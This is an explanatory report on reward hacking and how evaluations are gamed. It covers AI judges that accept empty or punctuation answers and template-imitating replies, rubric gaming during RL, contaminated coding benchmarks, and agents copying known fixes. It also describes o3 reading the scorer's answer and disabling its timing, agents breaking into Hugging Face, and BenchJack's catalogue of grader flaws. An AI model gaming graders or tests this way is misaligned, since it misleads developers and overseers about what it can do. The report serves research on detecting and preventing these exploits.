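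Five reward models trained on the same ratings can still make the same mistake. If raters prefer flattery, all five will learn to reward it, leaving no disagreement between them to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 study, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

Developers who know about a bias can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps an LLM from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. Like style control on Chatbot Arena, this penalty corrects only a bias that someone has thought to measure. Applying it also requires a way to tell when a user's belief is false.

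### Aids for raters

Better ratings would address the problem at its source. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help people check facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

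People still did better on the sentences where the AI system's confidence was lowest. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI system. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI system's output. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. These helped when the system's own verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but raters also followed it when it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than raters without help. Showing raters two opposing arguments didn't help either.

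With the quotations, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Part of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and some raters had taken part in both. The study measured only the accuracy of ratings and didn't train an LLM on them to see whether the LLM would mislead people less.

Earlier attempts had mixed results too. Jain and colleagues describe CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work. It caught more errors than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debates between AI systems have helped human judges only when the debaters knew something the judges didn't.

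Aids can also stop helping as raters improve. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who adopts such an aid therefore has to keep comparing raters who use it with raters who work alone.

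## AI models used as judges of other models

Developers often use one LLM instead of human raters to grade another's work. An AI judge is usually an ordinary LLM following written instructions, so unlike a reward model, it can start without thousands of human ratings. It is also cheap. At the April 2026 prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), GPT-5.4 could read a question and two answers totalling 1,500 words for about half a cent.

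Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, which is the main argument for using AI judges. But an AI judge can make mistakes that no person would make, and a model trained on its verdicts can learn to write answers that cause them.

### Comparisons, rubrics and reference answers

In a comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Judges can also score a single answer or rank a longer list (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). A comparison needs no definition of a good answer, but it can't reveal that both answers are bad.

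A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. For a question about a sudden headache, the criteria might be that the answer lists warning signs (weight 5), says when to go to hospital (3) and mentions common harmless causes (2). The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets only the first and third scores 7 out of 10. Developers use rubrics in fields such as medicine, where an answer can be good in some respects and poor in others.

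The third method is to give the judge a correct answer and ask whether the new one matches it. An ordinary program can do this for many maths problems, but it may not recognise "180 minutes" as the same answer as "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but rejected about 14% of correct ones. The programs did worse on answers from stronger models.

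Huang and colleagues checked answers with the program first and used an AI judge only on those the program rejected. A small model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the program alone.

### Empty answers that won

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly an AI judge could fail. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. A "null model" that gave the same meaningless reply to every request won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length, while the best verified real model had won 57.5%. The adjustment helped the null model because its reply was short, and without it the null model won 76.9%.

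Fixed replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4 did not simply accept any claim of quality. The successful reply tampered with the judging by imitating the layout of the form in which GPT-4 received the two answers, which led it to misidentify the text it was supposed to grade. The researchers designed the reply without seeing the benchmark's requests. Anyone who read it would have noticed the trick, but people use automatic benchmarks to avoid reading the answers.

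A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simpler failure by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on questions with known answers when its responses suddenly shrank to a few words. The model had stopped solving the problems and was producing only phrases that introduced a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still accepted these responses, even though it had been given the correct answers.

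Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. But GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each accepted at least one of the answers more than half the time on at least one question set.

The usual check, comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, would not have revealed the problem. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But models rarely answer with a lone colon, so a sample of their answers doesn't show how a judge would treat one.

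Asking the judges to reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but for a smaller model in the same family it raised the rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped much more. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because it could then only compare two answers. Removing the question won't work where the judge needs it to understand the answer.

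The best remedy was more training. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 responses to their opening sentences, labelled them all as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges accepted almost none of the near-empty answers and agreed with people about as well as before.

### Which flaws remain in newer judges

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the old preference for long answers had almost disappeared. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for every judge. However, the researchers used only one set of instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

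Some judges favoured an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of 50%. GPT-5.4 chose its favoured position about 58% of the time, and the small Qwen 3 8B about 69%. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when asked the same question again, because it kept repeating the same bias.

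Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88.

Some recent models still accept near-empty answers. In a November 2026 paper, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested judges with 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted the other kinds. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of the problems. The audit covered only judges small enough to run alongside training on one graphics card, so it doesn't show how the largest commercial models would do. It also didn't repeat the null-model trick, though Qwen3.6-35B accepted a reply posing as an official notice to the grader on only 0.6% of the problems.

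Judges also change their verdicts when someone argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or AI-written. Trivial changes to the instructions altered 2% to 9% of their verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25% to 71%, and a second LLM that adapted its arguments altered 62% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model under trivial changes but ranked only sixth under sustained objections. The most effective opening was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

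The researchers chose cases on which judges were likely to be unsure, so ordinary verdicts should be harder to shift. Most of the changes were from right to wrong, partly because a judge that is usually right has more right verdicts to reverse. If 80 of a judge's 100 verdicts are right and pressure reverses ten at random, about eight of those will become wrong and two will become right. The weakness matters most when an AI agent can reply to the model supervising it. A judge that grades a finished answer and receives no reply isn't exposed to this kind of pressure.

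### Gaming a rubric in training

A flaw that rarely matters in a single evaluation can matter a great deal in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The danger is the bias term, which training can keep increasing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. At each stage of training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong only if all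 three regraders rejected it.

With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores were still rising, so the decline wasn't visible in them. With the stronger judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model kept improving on HealthBench.

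Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, when they assumed it had made a point it never stated, or when it was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics' criteria only added marks, so a model could keep adding material, and a false statement didn't lower its score unless a criterion happened to cover it.

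*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same few. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. The method raised the scores that a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3% on a difficult version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a research benchmark. It makes a rubric harder to game but doesn't add criteria that the rubric's author forgot.

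### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

In maths experiments, Huang and colleagues trained an AI judge to recognise correct answers, and it became more accurate than the model they had started from. But when they used it to train another model, that model learned to fool it. The original judge also had flaws, but nobody saw a model exploit them.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the paper with the 14 worthless answers, offers an explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to try it and the judge happens to accept it. In these experiments, the model wrote 256 answers at each step, eight to each of 32 questions. A flaw's expected rewards per step, which Lyu and colleagues call its exposure, are therefore

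256 × how often the model tries it × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a model produces 256 answers per training step. The judge accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 1,000 answers, so it is rewarded 256 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.23 times per step. The judge accepts a second kind only 40% of the time, but the model produces it once in 100 answers, so it is rewarded 256 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 1.02 times per step. If each kind becomes common after about 300 rewards, the second would need about 300 steps at this rate and the first about 1,300. An auditor who looked only at the judge's acceptance rates would worry more about the first kind, even though the second would become common sooner.

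To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. The model produced the worthless answers on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so before the main training they taught it from examples of its own correct work, with some replaced by worthless answers. They varied which kinds of worthless answer were common, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

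A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the flaw with the judge's highest acceptance rate would have been right in 6 of the 12, and choosing the flaw the model tried most would have been right in 2. In five runs, the first flaw to take hold was neither of these.

In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the flaws so that the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. They recorded their forecasts before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

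Acceptance rates are still informative. Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploited flaws from the rest. If one of each is picked at random, exposure ranks the exploited flaw higher 97% of the time, and acceptance alone does so 94% of the time. Exposure is better mainly at predicting which flaw comes first.

This also explains the earlier puzzle. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges, each with an identical starting model. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so on 13%. On hard questions, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Learning to recognise correct answers had made the judge better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting fake ones.

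All the exploitation happened on hard questions. This training method compares each answer with the seven others to the same question, so an accepted answer counts for more if the judge rejects most of the rest. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, each accepted one gets a weight of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

The vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of answers to hard questions and about 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives weights of about 1.9 and 0.7. The flaw in the example, with its 40% acceptance rate, would do better than the average answer on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so training would encourage it on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

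Fixing one flaw may only redirect the model to another. In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that had previously become dominant. The model exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure also can't predict what happens after the model starts exploiting the first flaw. In several runs, a second flaw later became more common than the first because the judge accepted it more often.

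The evidence comes from one small model, and in the main runs planted flaws replaced about a quarter of the teaching examples. The 12 successful predictions also share only three starting models, so they are less independent than they look. Larger models might find tricks that aren't on any list, and nobody can calculate those tricks' exposure in advance.

### Steadiness and sensitivity

Most tests of AI judges check that a verdict stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the answers or their formatting. A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass all these tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when the substance changes.

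One test of this used judgments of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, moving "in older adults" to the front of the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older adults" changes only the style, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Replacing "older adults" with "adults" widens the claim, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" makes it more certain. If the evidence supports only the original sentence, the judge should mark down both of these stronger claims.

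Three people independently labelled 478 edits without knowing what each was meant to do, and the researchers kept the edits whose majority label matched the intended effect. Seven judges then graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's pass mark so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the style edits, which let them compare judges at similar levels of consistency.

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of style edits and only 31.9% of edits to substance. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits to substance. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim wider (38%) than when it made a claim more certain (26%), and they changed only 21% of the time when an edit removed a word like "may".

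The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. A different pass mark would have caught more changes of substance but raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues left padding out of the steadiness score because the human readers couldn't agree on whether adding detail changed a claim. The paper's abstract also reports an effect of asking models to be accurate, which the results section lists as not measured. But the main figures still show that a steady judge can miss most of what it is supposed to detect.

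### What agreement with people proves

Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that agreement is possible without understanding the answers. They built simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two answers people had labelled as better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

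| Set of labels | Right from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (people's votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

To remove the advantage of long answers, RewardBench makes the preferred answer no longer than the other. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents answers in several styles, so style is a poor guide to which answer is right.

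The best judges agree with about 85% of the human votes on MT-Bench, so they must be using more than surface features. But a judge with that score may still do badly when surface features are misleading. Suppose these features point to the preferred answer in 67 of 100 pairs and to the wrong one in the other 33. A judge that got all of the 67 right and 18 of the 33 would score 85% overall, but only 55% on the misleading pairs, little better than a coin toss. Another judge with the same overall score might get 85% of each kind right. To distinguish the two, developers should also report the score on the misleading pairs alone.

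The high figure for MT-Bench may also mean that people themselves preferred certain styles, the problem that style control addresses on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from the possibility that better answers also happened to look different. In either case, a judge could agree with people by sharing their taste in presentation.

Luck inflates agreement too. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

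kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the drop to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their 85% leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from how the judges handle ties. A developer who quotes either figure should state which cases it covers.

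### Auditing a judge before using it

An audit of a judge model should begin with real answers from the task at hand, because a model can be good at one kind of judging and bad at another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th at matching people's preferences but 20th at recognising correct answers.

People should grade a few hundred of these answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the auditor should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with their panel on medical rubrics, Qwen3-30B wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria and wrongly refused 1.0%. GPT-5's errors were much more even, at 4.4% and 3.0%. Wrong acceptances are the greater danger in training because the model being trained can learn to produce answers that trigger them.

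The auditor should then show the judge each pair in both orders. The auditor should also test it on answers that are certain to be bad, such as empty answers, unfinished answers and good answers to a different question. If the judge accepts none of 300 bad answers of one kind, it probably accepts fewer than 1% of that kind overall. Another test uses pairs that differ by one small edit, some in style and some in substance. People should confirm which edits are which.

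If the judge will be used in training, the auditor also needs a sample of answers from the model that the judge will help train. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers from each starting model, about 5% of the number in one training run. A flaw absent from the sample could earn at most about 0.2 rewards per step, well below the 1.9 that the first flaw to take hold always had in their main runs. The auditor has to repeat the calculation for each new model, because a flaw that never appears in one model's answers may be common in another's.

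No list of known flaws is complete, so training needs a check that the model isn't trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues used two. A panel of stronger judges applied the same rubric, which can reveal that the training judge is misapplying it. Other judges worked without a rubric, which can reveal that the rubric leaves something out. If the training score keeps rising while results on either check fall, training should stop.

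A panel of judges, like a group of reward models, helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad answers and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel accepts 2.8% of bad answers. If they all make the same mistakes, it still accepts 10%, at three times the cost of one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how strongly judges' errors are correlated, separately from each judge's accuracy.

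Norman and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes update the models behind their services without announcing it. A developer who keeps the audit's questions and human grades can rerun the audit every few weeks to check whether the judge has changed. Otherwise, the developer might mistake a change in the judge for an improvement in the model it is grading.

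## Automated tests for coding and computer-use agents

An AI judge can accept an empty answer that looks like the start of a solution. When the answer is a computer program, developers can avoid this by running it. If the program should add 2 and 3, a test checks whether it returns 5, however well its author explains it. Automated tests also cost little to run, so developers use them to train models as well as compare them.

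Most of these tests now grade agents, which are LLMs connected to software that lets them read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. Coding agents edit programs, while computer-use agents operate websites and desktop applications. After a computer-use agent finishes, a script checks, for example, whether the right file exists. But an agent that can act on a computer can also reach other files stored there, which may include the answers or the grading program.

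### How SWE-bench works

The best-known test of coding agents is SWE-bench, released in 2023. It consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects. A typical task is based on a fault that a user reported and a programmer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that the fault disappears.

The grading uses the project's own tests, which the agent doesn't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets. Some tests fail on the faulty code and pass after a correct fix. The others pass both before and after the fix, so they detect whether the agent broke something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

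Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. One test checks 29 February 2024, and 40 others check ordinary dates. An agent can pass all 41 by correcting the leap-year rule, or by adding a special case for 29 February 2024 and leaving every other leap year wrong.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and advised other developers to do the same.

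A high score on such a benchmark can be misleading. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the agent may have interfered with the grading. The tests may also pass wrong solutions, or fail to check for things that matter to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

### Answers seen in training

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions or answers. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because it uses popular projects whose fixes are public. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One task's tests required an option with a specific name that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the release notes for a later version of the project.

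OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

This proves that the models had seen some answers but doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, and rearranged or rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

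To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers also disguised tasks newer than the models. Scores on those tasks held steady, although the agents needed more steps, so familiarity probably explains most of the fall on the older tasks.

Some of that familiarity is useful. A programmer who knows a popular project well will fix it faster, and so will a model. But a company that buys a coding agent for its own private code won't get this benefit, so the public score will overstate how well the agent performs there.

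### Tests that reject good fixes or accept bad ones

OpenAI also audited the tests. It chose 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular way of writing the fix in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked for features that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

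These were tasks that a strong model found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Tests that reject good fixes lower scores. With contamination, they also skew comparisons between models that face the same tests, because a model can pass them from memory. Suppose two models are equally good at fixing faults and each solves 400 of the 418 sound tasks, but one also remembers enough to pass 40 of the 82 flawed ones. That model scores 88% and the other scores 80%.

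OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

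Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how they repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The repaired version has 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected flaws. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

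Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. One was supposed to rewrite any database query but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security setting that blocked only the two inputs used in the tests. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, which sets tasks on the command line, wrong solutions passed for only 2 of 62 tasks.

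The auditors were looking for such solutions, and an agent that hasn't seen the tests would rarely write them by chance. When they re-examined 142 passing solutions from eight entries on an earlier Terminal-Bench, they confirmed problems in only four. As with AI judges, the damage depends on both how often a model tries a trick and whether the grader accepts it. A model trained against a weak set of tests gets many chances to find what they miss.

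For each of the 23 tasks, the auditors also supplied a new test that catches the wrong solution. But tests only try examples, whereas a computer-checked proof has to cover every case.

### What maintainers would accept

A fix can also be correct but not good enough to use. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

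The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so a rejection didn't always mean that a fix was bad. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted had an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

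Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or a style that didn't match the rest of the project. In more serious cases, the fix broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem. METR also tried counting a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap hardly changed, so the need for small final corrections wasn't its main cause.

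Training that rewards only passing tests doesn't teach a model to write code that people can easily maintain, so the models may not have been gaming the tests. METR also warns that the result doesn't show what agents are capable of, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

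### Agents that look up the answer

IQuestLab, an AI developer, announced in 2026 that its IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from official fixes in the projects' stored history of code changes. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment, which included changes made after each fault was reported. When IQuestLab repeated the test without access to those changes, the model scored 76.2%.

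Copying was also common among stronger models. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used an AI model to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

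In both cases the score fell much less than the amount of copying would suggest. IQuest-Coder lost only 5 points, although a quarter of its 81.4% is about 20. Dan and colleagues found something similar when a leading model copied fixes from GitHub, which hosts most open-source code. The table compares the three cases.

| Model | Tasks solved with a copied fix, as a share of all tasks | Loss after blocking access | Copied tasks it could still solve |
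|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | about 20% | 5 points | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 55% | 14 points | about 74% |
| Unnamed leading model | 48% | 16 points | 68% |

The first two figures in the last column are estimates that assume all the lost points came from copied tasks. Based on these estimates, agents often seem to copy fixes they could have worked out themselves, so counting copied answers overstates how much a score is inflated.

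The remaining inflation matters because it varies so much between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, restricting access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by almost 21. Inflation can also change rankings. On a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with normal access (79.2% to 79.0%) but lower with restricted access (71.6% to 75.2%).

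Programmers look things up all the time, so copying a fix from the web isn't always misconduct. But a score that depends on finding the exact fix online is weak evidence of how an agent will handle new faults, because the web rarely contains one for those.

### Agents that interfere with the grader

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more direct gaming. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as quickly as possible. Instead, its program found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

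METR detected reward hacking by o3 in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added various instructions to one task, such as asking o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, and it still planned to game the scorer in most runs. It seemed to understand the request, because when METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

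Models may learn these habits in training, since training environments resemble the benchmarks. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, reports that models copied existing fixes during early training as well as in evaluations, and describes removing the leaked material. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui gave several recent models hard coding tasks in a sealed environment that didn't contain the answers. Nearly all the models looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that they had learned to do this in training environments where it worked. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine how the models were trained.

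In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

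An agent given an impossible task, like the LLM in the RLHF reading experiment, can raise its score only by gaming the grader. A broken task can therefore add an error to a score and may also lead agents to look for ways around the grader. In training, it can reward the agents that find them.

### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built a tool called BenchJack to find out how far benchmarks could be gamed. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades answers, search the benchmark for flaws, and then try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent must run the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

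Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks in May 2026, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The ten also included WebArena, which tests computer use on websites, and OSWorld, which tests it on a desktop. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its method worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

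The researchers sorted the flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the official solutions |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs something the agent wrote as if it were part of the grader |
| Manipulable AI judge | Text in the agent's answer can act as instructions to the model grading it |
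| Weak matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring | Meeting an easier condition earns full marks |
| Misplaced trust | The grader believes a report that the agent was able to alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as open internet access |

Poor isolation and misplaced trust caused most of the near-perfect scores. These flaws don't depend on a task's content, so a single method can work on every task. There were more gaps in the scoring, but an agent usually has to exploit those one task at a time.

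The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original methods, but BenchJack could usually find new ones. Only AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro became much harder to game after one round. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each could still be gamed, and none could on WebArena and OSWorld.

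The other benchmarks needed a new design. Patching individual weaknesses doesn't remove the cause if the agent and the grader share an environment. The figure of zero means only that BenchJack could find no more weaknesses, and a stronger attacker might succeed. The repairs also don't prevent a model that has memorized the answers from using them.

### Whether published scores were gamed

BenchJack was built to look for flaws that an ordinary agent might never try to exploit. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna coding models were vulnerable. The developers removed the leaked project histories, ran the tests, and checked the runs using an AI judge and human reviewers. They reported no significant reward hacking.

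The objection holds for any particular score. BenchJack's near-perfect results and o3's rate of 0.7% on HCAST measure different things, so neither implies the other. A benchmark that is completely open to gaming may still give an accurate score to a model that doesn't try to game it.

Some published scores were inflated, including IQuest-Coder's, and the model copied without being told to. The Laguna report also mentions evidence of gaming on a public leaderboard. Because the inflation ranges from almost nothing to about 20 points, readers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

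A benchmark's past record doesn't guarantee that its scores for newer models are reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same on SWE-Bench Pro with and without access to the answers, but Opus 4.8 scored 14 points higher with access. The leak hadn't changed, but the newer model made more use of it. Developers who publish a score should therefore say what the agent could access and whether anyone checked how it got its answers. A score without that information is weaker evidence, though the omission doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

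### Private and fresh tasks

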